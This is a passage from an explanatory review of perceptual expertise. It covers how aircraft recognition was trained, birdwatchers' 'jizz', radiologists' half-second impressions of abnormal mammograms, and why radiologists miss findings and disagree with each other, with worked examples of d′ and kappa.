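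This experiment directly compared training by labelled examples with training by feedback, which nobody did with chick sexers. It has two weaknesses. The test used the same 20 slides as the training, so trainees might have learned to recognise the pictures rather than the planes. The test also asked them to write names from memory, which only the feedback group had practised.

Words still mattered when students learned mainly through feedback. In another study, 196 students drew eight planes from memory at the end of a course of mostly corrected practice. Their instructors had pointed out a few features of each plane in tips such as "beer-bottle fuselage". When Gibson's team averaged the drawings, features named in class were often too large, and some of the averaged drawings resembled caricatures. The instructors' descriptions had apparently changed how the students remembered the planes'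 shapes.

### Ten minutes with a chart

Twenty years later, the US Navy was still teaching aircraft recognition with briefly flashed images. In 1965 Gavurin, a psychologist at the Navy's training-device centre, reported what appears to be the strongest evidence against training with feedback alone, in *An Evaluation of Various Tachistoscopic and WEFT Techniques in Aircraft Recognition*. In the experiment, 56 students learned to identify eight foreign aircraft seen from below. Each round showed all eight in random order, and the experimenter gave the right answer after every response. Students continued until they got a whole round right.

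| How the students learned | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Flashes of 14 thousandths of a second | 37.0 |
| Flashes of 75 thousandths of a second | 33.4 |
| Short flashes, with a chart of the planes to consult at first | 20.9 |
| Ten minutes studying the planes' parts one plane at a time, then short flashes | 18.3 |
| Looking for as long as they liked | 16.9 |
| Ten minutes studying the parts of all eight planes side by side, then short flashes | 7.3 |

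Students who had studied all eight planes together needed a fifth as many rounds as those who learned from short flashes and feedback alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of studying features, because the students who did so also had ten extra minutes with the pictures. The flashes were hard to learn from largely because they were so short. Students who got feedback and could look for as long as they wanted needed fewer than half as many rounds as those shown short flashes, about the same number as students who had first studied the planes one at a time.

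The fairest comparison is between the two groups that studied for ten minutes. The group with the side-by-side chart did much better, and shortly afterwards it also remembered more, naming an average of 15.9 out of 16 pictures against 12.4. Gavurin told both groups to pay attention to the wings, engines, fuselage and tail, but they had to find the differences between planes themselves, which is much easier when all the planes are in view.

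Gibson had found no significant benefit from introducing similar planes together, but his 40-plane course introduced them only in pairs and left many other lookalikes unpaired. Gavurin's experiment had only 8 to 11 students in each group, and they learned a single view of each plane, whereas a spotter has to recognise a plane from any angle.

### Which method survived?

According to Vicory, the American services combined the two methods, with instructors describing a plane's parts using slides and then drilling the class with flashes. In a 1961 manual quoted by Gavurin, the Navy mocked "the late, lamentable WEFT System", even though its courses still began with WEFT-like descriptions.

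Britain adopted a gentler system in about 1956. Charles Sargeant, the editor of a military recognition journal, gave students a set of named "key" pictures and a larger set of unnamed "target" pictures, some of which showed aircraft that weren't in the key pictures. According to a British cadet manual, also called *Aircraft Recognition*, cadets start with the easiest views, write down each target's name as soon as they identify it, and use each solved picture to help with the next. The instructor supervises but doesn't teach in the usual sense. Allan found in a trial that students learned better from Sargeant's system than from WEFT.

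Gibson had wanted a course built around the planes that people confuse. He sorted the planes into families, starting with the number of engines and then the number of tails, and picked one or two features that separated each plane from its nearest relatives. The B-24 bomber, for example, has oval tail fins, while the similar Halifax has triangular ones. He insisted that no verbal system could replace practice, and that these rules would only help students start making the distinctions. He tried the course informally and thought it was a great success. Administrative obstacles kept him from comparing it with the regular course, and the project ended when the Army Air Forces sharply cut its training.

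A US Army programme at Fort Bliss used a similar method in the 1960s to teach trainees 16 aircraft in four sets of lookalikes. Trainees saw planes side by side and described the differences aloud, then practised naming planes from single pictures and were shown the right answer. After sixteen 50-minute sessions they averaged 95%. When tested on smaller pictures of the same planes from angles they had not seen in training, they averaged 61%. A group trained by the combined WEFT and flash method scored 20% on that test. The Fort Bliss trainees had spent 2.3 times as long on each aircraft, so the trial can't show how much of their lead came from the method.

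The checklist is still in use. *It's a Plane* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that a US Army manual issued in 2016 describes aircraft by wing, engine, fuselage and tail. The 2017 edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017), says the skill is still necessary despite electronic identification: "Soldiers cannot blindly depend on automation to do their jobs for them."

### Jizz and the bird without a tail

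Experienced birdwatchers can often name a bird that is too far away, or gone too quickly, to make out any particular feature. They recognise it by its general look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey writes that they see the jizz as a whole and can't say which features make it up.

Renshaw wanted his students to see planes in the same way. But birdwatchers learn to recognise jizz after a great deal of practice, and they usually begin with books that point out features. The willow tit, for example, is almost identical to the marsh tit but has a distinct wing patch that the marsh tit lacks. Gibson's trial suggests that telling beginners to attend only to the whole doesn't help them form the expert's impression any sooner.

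Birdwatchers regard jizz as reliable but generally want objective confirmation. Gary Allport of the conservation group BirdLife International told Horsey a story that shows why. Some birdwatchers saw a distant wader with a jizz that none of them knew. Word spread and a crowd gathered, but the bird stayed too far off to identify. When it eventually landed near the hide, it turned out to belong to a very common species and to have lost its tail.

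The birdwatchers were right that the bird looked wrong, but they couldn't tell from an overall impression which part was responsible. Someone checking feature by feature would have noticed the missing tail, given a close enough view. Confirming identifications probably also helps birdwatchers keep learning. A slide has a known answer, but an observer gets no feedback from a bird that flies off unconfirmed, so a confident mistake may go uncorrected for years.

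### A rule for tanks

Biederman and Shiffrar thought the approach they had used with chicks would also work for tanks. NATO infantry had to tell their own side's tanks from those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Most people had seen both on television without learning the difference. Biederman and Shiffrar derived a single rule from side-view drawings of seven tanks in a US Army training study: if the back of the turret is completely curved, with no notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact.

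They preferred this to rules that combine features, which people find extremely hard to learn. For example, one could also identify the American M60 by its six wheels on the ground together with its curved hatch cover. They expected experienced observers to go beyond the rule and recognise particular models directly, for instance by spotting the grille at the back of a German Leopard.

They chose the rule to fit the seven drawings, and it sorts all of them correctly. The idea is plausible given how quickly their novices learned to sex pictures of chicks, but they did not test the rule on learners, on other tanks, or on photographs of tanks half hidden by trees.

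### Known answers and changing lists

These skills resemble chick sexing in the ways that matter most for training. The learner chooses from a fixed list of categories, and a teacher can know the right answer for each practice example. Guidance about where to look also seems to speed up learning. The benefit was slight in Gibson's trial, where both groups had hours of corrected practice, and large in Gavurin's, where one chart replaced dozens of rounds of guessing. Guidance may matter most at the start, before practice has revealed the same differences.

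The list of categories stays fixed only for the length of a course. The Army Air Forces often changed the planes on its list, which quickly put training films out of date. Even the correct name for a plane may not tell the observer what they need to know. Gibson pointed out that the enemy might have captured a plane of a friendly type, so a gunner could identify the type correctly and still be wrong about whose side it was on.

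## What can radiologists tell from half a second's look?

Radiologists can often tell an abnormal X-ray from a normal one after a fraction of a second, even when they don't know where the abnormality is. In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search* (1975), Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, which is too little time to look around an image. The radiologists classified about 70% of the films correctly, with a d′ of about 1. With unlimited time, their d′ rose to 2.5.

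Kundel and Nodine flashed images to measure what people could already do, whereas Renshaw had flashed pictures of aircraft to train them. The flash is too short for anyone to search the image, so whatever a radiologist reports must come from the first look.

A first look may simply land on the tumour, though. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers the chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. In a quarter of a second, the observers found 70% of the obvious cancers but only 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, also found that radiologists' success with flashed images depended on how visible the nodules were. Spotting an obvious tumour this way is fast object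 recognition, much like recognising a dog. In later experiments with mammograms, however, radiologists seem to respond to something besides the tumour.

### Abnormal, but where?

In 2013 Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed 55 radiologists 100 mammograms, half of which had subtle cancers, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds each. The radiologists distinguished abnormal from normal mammograms with a d′ of about 1, while people without medical training did little better than chance. Fifteen of the radiologists also clicked on an outline of the breasts to mark where they thought the cancer was, but they hit it no more often than random clicks would have. Radiologists can sense in about half a second that a medical image is abnormal, often without knowing where the abnormality is. Researchers call this impression the "gist of abnormality".

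In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tried to find out what produces the impression. They ran four experiments with 49 breast radiologists in total, who typically read more than 7,000 cases a year. The images came from 120 pairs of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The cancers were subtle masses or distortions of the tissue, 18 millimetres across on average. The researchers left out calcifications because spotting a bright white dot in under a second would not be surprising.

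In each trial of the main task, a radiologist saw the image for half a second, followed by a white outline of the breast. The radiologist clicked where an abnormality seemed most likely, then rated how normal or abnormal the image was. In every experiment, the researchers compared the ratings of images from women with cancer to those of images from healthy women.

| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
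|---|---|
| Both breasts of one woman, one with a lesion | 1.14 |
| A breast with a lesion beside a healthy woman's breast | 0.66 |
| A single breast with a lesion | 1.16 |
| The opposite breast, with no lesion | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, with only the fine detail left in | 0.96 |
| Both breasts, with only the coarse detail left in | 0.26 |
| A small patch of breast tissue with no lesion | 0.33 to 0.40 |

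The radiologists did as well with a single breast on the screen as with a normal pair, even though they had no symmetry to judge. Symmetry was an obvious possible cue, because a woman's two breasts usually look alike and cancer can disturb the match. When the researchers paired breasts from different women, performance dropped but stayed above chance.

Radiologists could also pick out women with cancer by looking only at the opposite breast, in which no lesion was visible. In the last experiment, 11 radiologists saw only small square patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. They did better than chance even when the patch contained no lesion, whichever breast it came from.

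Combining independent, equally good pieces of evidence multiplies d′ by the square root of their number, so eight patches with a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 would give about 0.9 to 1.1 for a whole breast. That is close to what radiologists achieve on a whole breast with a lesion, but higher than the 0.59 observed for the opposite breast, which is the fairer comparison. Neighbouring patches presumably look alike, so eight of them carry less information than eight independent samples would.

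Radiologists' d′ was about twice as high for the breast with the lesion as for the opposite one, which suggests that the lesion also contributes to the effect. About half of the effect remains when there is no lesion to see, and the rest comes from the lesion or from other changes on that side.

Dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, so the radiologists might just have been rating density. Two other radiologists rated the density of every image, and their ratings barely correlated with the first impressions (0.02 for pairs of breasts and 0.06 for single ones). Evans and colleagues admitted that this did not rule out density, partly because different people had made the two sets of ratings. In a later experiment, they had the same observers make both ratings from half-second views. When they analysed only images that an observer had put in the same density category, performance did not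 fall.

### Mammograms taken years before the cancer

If the opposite breast looks different in women with cancer, the affected breast may also look different before the cancer appears. Brennan and colleagues tested this with 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians from Australia and New Zealand. Each viewed 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. The images fell into five groups of 40, one of which was normal, and the researchers compared each of the other four with it. The d′ values in this table are converted from the median AUC, assuming bell curves of equal width.

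| Compared with normal mammograms | Median AUC | Range across readers | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast with a visible cancer | 0.81 | 0.65–0.92 | 1.3 |
| Opposite breast, no cancer | 0.65 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.5 |
| Two years earlier, cancer visible in hindsight | 0.64 | 0.48–0.75 | 0.5 |
| Two years earlier, no visible sign of cancer | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 | 0.2 |

The first two rows closely match the earlier experiments. The third row covers mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal, though experts could later see signs of cancer in them. Readers learned no more from a half-second look at these than from a look at the opposite breast, which had no lesion.

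For mammograms with no visible sign of cancer, 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the group did better than chance, but not that most individual readers did. With 40 images of each kind, a reader who was only guessing would usually score between about 0.37 and 0.63, and only two of the 23 scored higher than that.

All the readers saw the same images, so a few odd-looking mammograms could have raised everyone's scores. Brennan and colleagues found that the group result held when they removed the two most suspicious-looking images. They then averaged the ratings of the two best readers and removed images one by one, starting with the most suspicious. The difference from the normal mammograms remained significant until they had removed ten of the 40.

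*Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms* (Evans, Culpan and Wolfe, 2019) gives better reassurance because it used different images. It used 58 mammograms taken at an English hospital three years before women developed a visible cancer, and 58 from women who stayed healthy. It tested three groups: 21 observers practising in the United States, nearly all of them qualified radiologists; a similar group of nine in Britain; and 11 British radiographers, who read mammograms but are not doctors. The groups had almost identical d′ values of 0.21 to 0.22, so the effect is tiny but seems to be real, and it doesn't seem to depend on a medical degree.

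In a fourth experiment, Evans and colleagues mixed these early mammograms with others that showed visible cancers, as would happen in a clinic. The 18 observers, again from the United States, could no longer tell the early mammograms from normal ones (their average d′ of 0.13 was not significantly above zero). Brennan and colleagues had found an effect with a similar mixture. Evans and colleagues thought experience might explain the difference, because the six radiologists who worked only on breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 cases a year had a d′ of 1.0 on the early mammograms.

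This result for six people is hard to believe. They did almost as well on mammograms with no visible cancer as on those with visible cancer, and about five times as well as the observers in the other three experiments. If they averaged 1.0 while the whole group averaged 0.13, the other 12 must have averaged about −0.3, so they tended to rate the future cancer patients as more normal than the healthy women. There is no obvious reason why less experienced radiologists would be systematically wrong. The researchers picked out the six after seeing the data, and wanted a repeat with readers chosen in advance.

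### Practice, not seniority

Evans and colleagues also examined which kinds of experience were associated with this ability. Across the 41 observers in the first three experiments, the number of cases an observer had read in the past year explained 20% of the variation in d′. Years of experience explained 0.04%, and the share of working time spent on breast imaging explained even less. So a radiologist with five years' experience who reads 8,000 mammograms a year would probably do better than one with 30 years' experience who reads 1,500.

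*Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker version of the same pattern in 39 readers. Their ability to recognise visible cancers in half a second correlated at 0.33 with the number of screening cases they read per week and at −0.12 with their years of reading mammograms. But only two of the 39 such correlations in the study were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The evidence for the effect of volume comes mainly from the agreement between the two studies.

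Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that reading more cases improves the impression. Talented readers may take on more work, and high-volume readers may find out more often whether they were right. The other significant correlation, 0.32, was with the number of breast biopsies a reader had performed in the past year, and someone who performs a biopsy has good reason to look up the result. Neither study separated the effect of seeing many images from the effect of learning the answers.

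Gandomkar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a radiologist forms the same impression of an image twice. Each reader rated the same 160 images in two sessions about seven weeks apart. Readers' overall scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.62 between sessions for visible cancers, but their ratings of individual images were much less consistent. On the usual index of agreement, which has a maximum of 1 and a common minimum for research of 0.6, the median reader scored 0.52 against their own earlier ratings, and only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6. Agreement between different readers was only 0.31.

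When the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, however, the averages from the two sessions agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96. Something in the images must consistently make them look abnormal, but individual radiologists detect it unreliably.

The impression is also more useful when it is strong. Of the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed a visible cancer and two were normal. Random selection would give five of each. Of the 20 rated least abnormal, about five showed a cancer and four were normal, which is close to chance. Radiologists therefore have good reason to take a strong sense of abnormality seriously, but they learn very little from sensing nothing and need to keep searching.

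### A template or a texture?

Kundel and Nodine thought that a radiologist's first look began a search. In their account, the radiologist compares the whole image with a mental template of a normal one, learned from many films, and forms a first impression of where it differs. The radiologist then looks directly at those places to check them.

Evans, Wolfe and colleagues proposed that radiologists pick up a signal that isn't tied to any location in the image. People can tell a beach from a city street in a fraction of a second without recognising any particular object, apparently by taking in statistical properties of the whole scene, such as the sizes and orientations of its parts. Radiologists may have learned to do the same with the texture of breast tissue. Brennan and colleagues compare this to glancing at a shelf of textbooks, where you can tell that it probably doesn't hold a romance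 novel, but not where to look for one. When you glance at a kitchen, by contrast, you can tell where the toaster is likely to be.

The best-known evidence for the second account is that radiologists can't say where the abnormality is, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. In the 2016 experiment with pairs of breasts, 21% of clicks on images from women with cancer hit the right region, against 18% expected by chance. With only 14 radiologists, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to locate lesions. The radiologists also had to remember the position, because they clicked on an outline after the image had gone. Moving one's eyes to a suspicious spot doesn't require that memory.

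In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) tested whether readers can detect a lesion without being able to locate it. They varied how obvious the lesion was and how dense the breast was, and found that readers could get some information about location from a brief display. Evans and colleagues accept that radiologists can sometimes locate lesions after half a second. The older chest X-ray results also fit the template account, since visible tumours were much easier to detect in a brief display.

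Responses to images with no lesion are better evidence for a global signal, because a radiologist who senses something abnormal in the opposite breast, or in a mammogram taken years before the cancer, can't have glimpsed a tumour. Brennan and colleagues also tested whether readers were glimpsing lesions by luck. If they were, they should have rated images as more abnormal when the lesion was large or near the centre of the screen, but neither size nor distance from the centre made a detectable difference. This test used only the two best readers' ratings and 40 images in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

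The two accounts are compatible. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) think there are probably two kinds of first impression. This would explain why d′ falls by about half, but not to zero, when the lesion is absent. A template could also include the texture of normal tissue, so a mammogram could deviate from it everywhere at once. The experiments with lesion-free images are evidence against the narrower claim that the first impression always comes from a particular place in the image.

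Nobody yet knows what the texture is. In the 2016 experiments, blurring the images to leave only coarse detail removed most of the signal, but removing the coarse detail made no significant difference. This was unexpected because people usually get the gist of ordinary scenes from coarse detail first. Raat and Evans followed this up in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (2023) by showing 34 radiologists filtered mammograms, including some taken before any lesion was visible. Evans and colleagues suggest that genes that predispose a woman to cancer might also alter the structure of her breast tissue, but they haven't tested this.

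### Is a first impression any use?

None of these researchers suggests that clinics should read mammograms in half a second. In a 2021 experiment by Gandomkar and colleagues, 19 radiologists had an average AUC of 0.77 after a half-second look and 0.90 when they read the same 60 cases normally. In most of these experiments, at least half of the images came from women who had cancer or would develop it. Cancer is so much rarer in screening that even with a d′ of 1, most "abnormal" verdicts would be false alarms. For mammograms with no visible sign of cancer, d′ was only 0.2. If 5 in 1,000 women were going to develop cancer, an unbiased observer's verdict of "abnormal" at that d′ would raise a woman's probability from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

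The impression might still be useful if it contained information that careful reading misses. In the same experiment, radiologists' first impressions of the cancers were essentially uncorrelated with their ratings of the same cancers in normal reading. Multiplying the two ratings together raised the average radiologist's AUC by about 3%. The set contained only 19 cancers, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

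Something similar may happen in practice. Brennan and colleagues cite research on women whom radiologists called back for more tests because something seemed wrong, but in whom they found no cancer. These women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely as others to develop large or aggressive cancers over the next three to ten years. Their radiologists may have noticed an abnormal texture, or a real lesion that the follow-up tests missed.

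Gandomkar and colleagues also combined first impressions with a deep-learning program that looks for cancers in mammograms. On a set of 80 cases, the program had an AUC of 0.79 alone and 0.88 with the average first impression of 53 radiologists added. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.63 to 0.89 for the program and 0.79 to 0.94 for the combination), and no clinic could ask 53 radiologists to glance at every mammogram. Adding a single radiologist's impression gave an average gain of about 3%, and the impressions of 19 of the 53 radiologists did not improve the result.

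It would be more practical for software to produce the first impression. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) reports that measurements of a whole mammogram can predict how abnormal it will look to radiologists at first sight. A program trained to predict these impressions would be as stable as the average of many readers, but it would also copy their mistakes. To find early signs of cancer, it would make more sense to train a program on data about which women later developed the disease.

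Programs can already pick out some of these women. In 2026 researchers at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm reported that they had run three commercial cancer-detection systems on 88,963 old mammograms from 31,394 women, according to HospiMedica's *AI Mammography Tools Detect Early Breast Cancer Signs Years Before Diagnosis*. When set to raise false alarms on 10% of healthy women, the systems flagged up to 19.7% of the future patients six years before diagnosis, The ASCO Post's *Can AI Provide an Early Alert for Breast Cancer Before Diagnosis* reports. That is a d′ of about 0.4, twice what radiologists managed from a glimpse two or three years before the cancer was visible. The comparison is rough, because the systems analysed the whole image without a time limit. They are also built to detect lesions, so they may have found small tumours that radiologists had overlooked as well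 as differences in texture.

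## Why do expert radiologists miss findings and disagree with one another?

Radiologists miss many findings even when they can study an image for as long as they like. L. Henry Garland, an American radiologist, began publishing on this in 1949, when health services were X-raying large numbers of people for tuberculosis. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists a result from that year in which observers disagreed on 10–20% of chest X-rays from people with suspected tuberculosis. In Garland's later study of 5,000 chest X-rays, which *Let us talk about mistakes* dates to 1959, readers disagreed with one another about 30% of the time and with their own earlier readings 21% of the time. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Garland also found that radiologists misread 33% of abnormal films, judged against an expert consensus.

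### Four per cent or thirty?

Brady gives modern error rates of about 3–5% for the images radiologists report in everyday practice, but about 30% for images in retrospective studies. Many of those studies start from patients who turned out to be ill.

Most of the difference comes from the normal images. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are abnormal, misses 30 of the abnormal ones and reports a false finding on 9 of the normal ones. That makes 39 errors across all 1,000 images, or 3.9%, but a patient with an abnormality has a 30% chance that the radiologist will miss it.

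Both figures can be worked out from *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, which describes 5,722 everyday chest X-rays from Britain. Seven consultants who specialised in the chest had reported 91% of them. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 92 cases, and the reports mentioned a suspicious abnormality in 61 of those (66.3%). The other 31 make up about 0.5% of all the X-rays. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on an X-ray, so not all 31 were necessarily mistakes.

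The everyday error rate may also be an underestimate. Researchers often estimate it by asking a second radiologist to read the same images, which misses any mistake that both readers make. In one study that Brady cites, two observers had major disagreements about 5–9% of emergency X-rays, which suggested an error rate of 3–6% per observer.

Recent figures for mammography are no better than Garland's. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, say that radiologists misdiagnose 10–30% of breast cancers at screening. Akwo, Trieu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, tested eight readers, who had interpreted mammograms for 17 years on average, on 32 cancers and 40 normal cases. The readers could compare each image with an earlier one of the same woman. They caught 80% of the cancers that appeared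 as calcifications but only 52% of those that appeared as a vague patch of density. Individual scores for the vague patches ranged from 14% (one out of seven) to 100%, but with only seven such cancers, the true spread in ability is probably narrower.

Many disagreements don't change the patient's care. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* includes a study of 512 CT scans of injured people. A second reader disagreed with the original report on 30% of the scans, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3%.

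### Looking at a nodule and not reporting it

An obvious explanation for a miss is that the radiologist never looked in the right place. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tested this by tracking the eyes of clinicians as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. They divided the misses into three kinds:

- In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule.
- In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on.
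- In a decision error, the clinician looks at the nodule for a long time, or keeps returning to it, but does not report it.

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) attributes about 30% of missed nodules to search errors, 25% to recognition errors and 45% to decision errors. The clinician had therefore looked at the nodule in about 70% of misses.

The distinction between recognition and decision errors is less reliable. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains that Kundel and Nodine counted a miss as a decision error if the radiologist had looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for more than 600 milliseconds. They assumed that anyone who looked for that long had recognised the nodule as a candidate and then rejected it. But *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues,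 2021) points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. It describes a study in which radiologists talked aloud while reading chest X-rays, and fewer of the misses were conscious rejections than the looking times had suggested.

Hospitals that review their own mistakes find different proportions. Brady reports that the radiologist failed to identify the abnormality in 60–80% of errors, and saw it but misjudged it in only 20–40%. The two sets of figures may be compatible, because a review committee usually has only the written report and so can't distinguish a nodule that someone studied for three seconds and dismissed from one that nobody looked at.

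The mix of errors also depends on the type of image. A CT scan is a stack of slices through the body, so structures don't overlap as they do on an X-ray. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung cancer screening with CT. But radiologists have much more to search. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists covered only 26% of the lung tissue on average, though that part contained 75% of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe don't regard this as carelessness, since experts learn which areas they can safely skip.

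Radiologists who miss a finding probably can't tell whether they never looked at it or looked at it and dismissed it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A trainee who is told only that they missed a nodule therefore doesn't know whether to search more widely or to take more seriously what they have already seen.

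An eye tracker could show radiologists where they have looked. In early work on chest X-rays, radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they saw an image again with marks on the places they had dwelt on, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*. Wu and Wolfe note that in other settings, telling people where they had looked did not help much.

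### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe demonstrated an extreme kind of recognition error in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last case. Twenty did not notice it. The picture was not too faint, since people could see it easily under other conditions. The radiologists spent nearly six seconds on those slices, and their eyes rested on the gorilla for about a third of a second on average.

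Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Wu and Wolfe explain that a radiologist looking for nodules attends to small, white, round things, and a gorilla has none of these features. This selective attention also makes experts fast at finding nodules.

The gorilla experiment does not show how often radiologists overlook real but unexpected disease. As radiologists have objected, gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist checking for pneumonia knows that the patient could also have cancer. Wolfe's group came closer to the clinical situation in a later laboratory task, in which non-experts looked for three specific pictures and also for anything from three broad categories, such as animals or hats. The participants missed over 30% of the items from the categories, even though they knew they were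 supposed to find them.

### Rare cancers are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment cited in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, observers missed 7% of targets when they appeared on half of the trials and 30% when they appeared on one trial in a hundred.

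Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer and half normal, to the usual workload of 14 breast radiologists under fictitious names. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after the trial ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one sitting, so half of the cases they saw were cancers. The table adds d′ and the criterion, c, calculated from the published rates.

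| | In the clinic, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c (higher is stricter) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target adopt a stricter criterion. The values of c fit this explanation, but a stricter criterion alone would also have cut false alarms to about 10%, rather than the observed 20%. The radiologists therefore seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic, perhaps because they stopped searching sooner. Whether they were worse is uncertain, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and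 an earlier laboratory study that Evans and colleagues cite found no effect of prevalence on AUC.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. But they may also have been more willing to say "abnormal" because a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for tests. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of prevalence in a hospital this way, because they cannot arrange for half of its screening patients to have cancer.

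A good training set contains a much higher proportion of abnormal images than most of a reader's later work, so a reader who misses 12% of cancers on the final test may miss far more at work.

### Finding one thing and missing another

Radiologists are also more likely to miss an abnormality when the same image contains another one. This is called "satisfaction of search", after a 1960s theory that radiologists stop looking once they have found something because they feel satisfied.

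In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the theory with faint, semi-transparent faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture contained zero, one or two faces, and some faces were much easier to see than others. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 50.0% of those that appeared with an easy one. Among 60 people with no medical training, the figures were 58.3% and 48.1%. The untrained group searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up on a picture if they had found nothing, but for only 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face and missed the hard one. Those who stopped soonest after finding an easy face tended to show the largest drop in hard faces found.

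This is good evidence that stopping early contributes to the misses in this task, but the pictures were not medical images and participants had an average of 30 seconds for each one. Experiments with real X-rays have often produced different results. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial nodule added. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, which is a change of criterion. It did not reduce their ability to detect those abnormalities or shorten the time they spent on an image.

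Adamo and colleagues review two other explanations. After finding one abnormality, a radiologist may look mainly for others like it, or may have less attention and memory left for the search. In radiology, most of these misses involve abnormalities that the reader looked at, which is hard to explain if the reader had simply stopped searching. The misses probably have more than one cause, and how much each contributes may depend on time pressure.

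### Measuring disagreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two radiologists is the share of images on which they give the same answer. This can be misleading, because two radiologists who each called 95% of images normal at random would still agree about 90% of the time.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

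A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what two people would achieve by guessing at their usual rates. Suppose two radiologists read 100 mammograms:

| | Reader B: abnormal | Reader B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: abnormal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reader A: normal | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Readers A and B agree on 10 + 75 = 85 images, so observed agreement is 0.85. Reader A says "abnormal" 20% of the time and reader B 15% of the time. By chance, both would say "abnormal" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of images and "normal" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means the readers achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

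Kappa depends on how common abnormal verdicts are, so values from different sets of images are hard to compare. If the readers had both said "abnormal" on 40 images and "normal" on 45, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of images, but kappa would have been 0.70. Kappa also does not measure accuracy, since two readers who make identical mistakes have a kappa of 1.

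### Ten radiologists and 115 pathologists

The best-known study of disagreement in mammography is *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994), by Joann Elmore and colleagues. Ten radiologists each read mammograms from 150 women, 27 of whom had breast cancer. The typical pair agreed on 78% of cases and had a kappa of 0.47, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. The two readers in the table agreed about as well.

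The radiologists differed most in how readily they sent women for further tests. Individual radiologists recommended an immediate work-up for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it. Differences in skill alone are unlikely to produce such a wide range of false alarms. Some radiologists apparently needed much less evidence than others before recommending a work-up, so feedback might make them agree more often without improving their perception.

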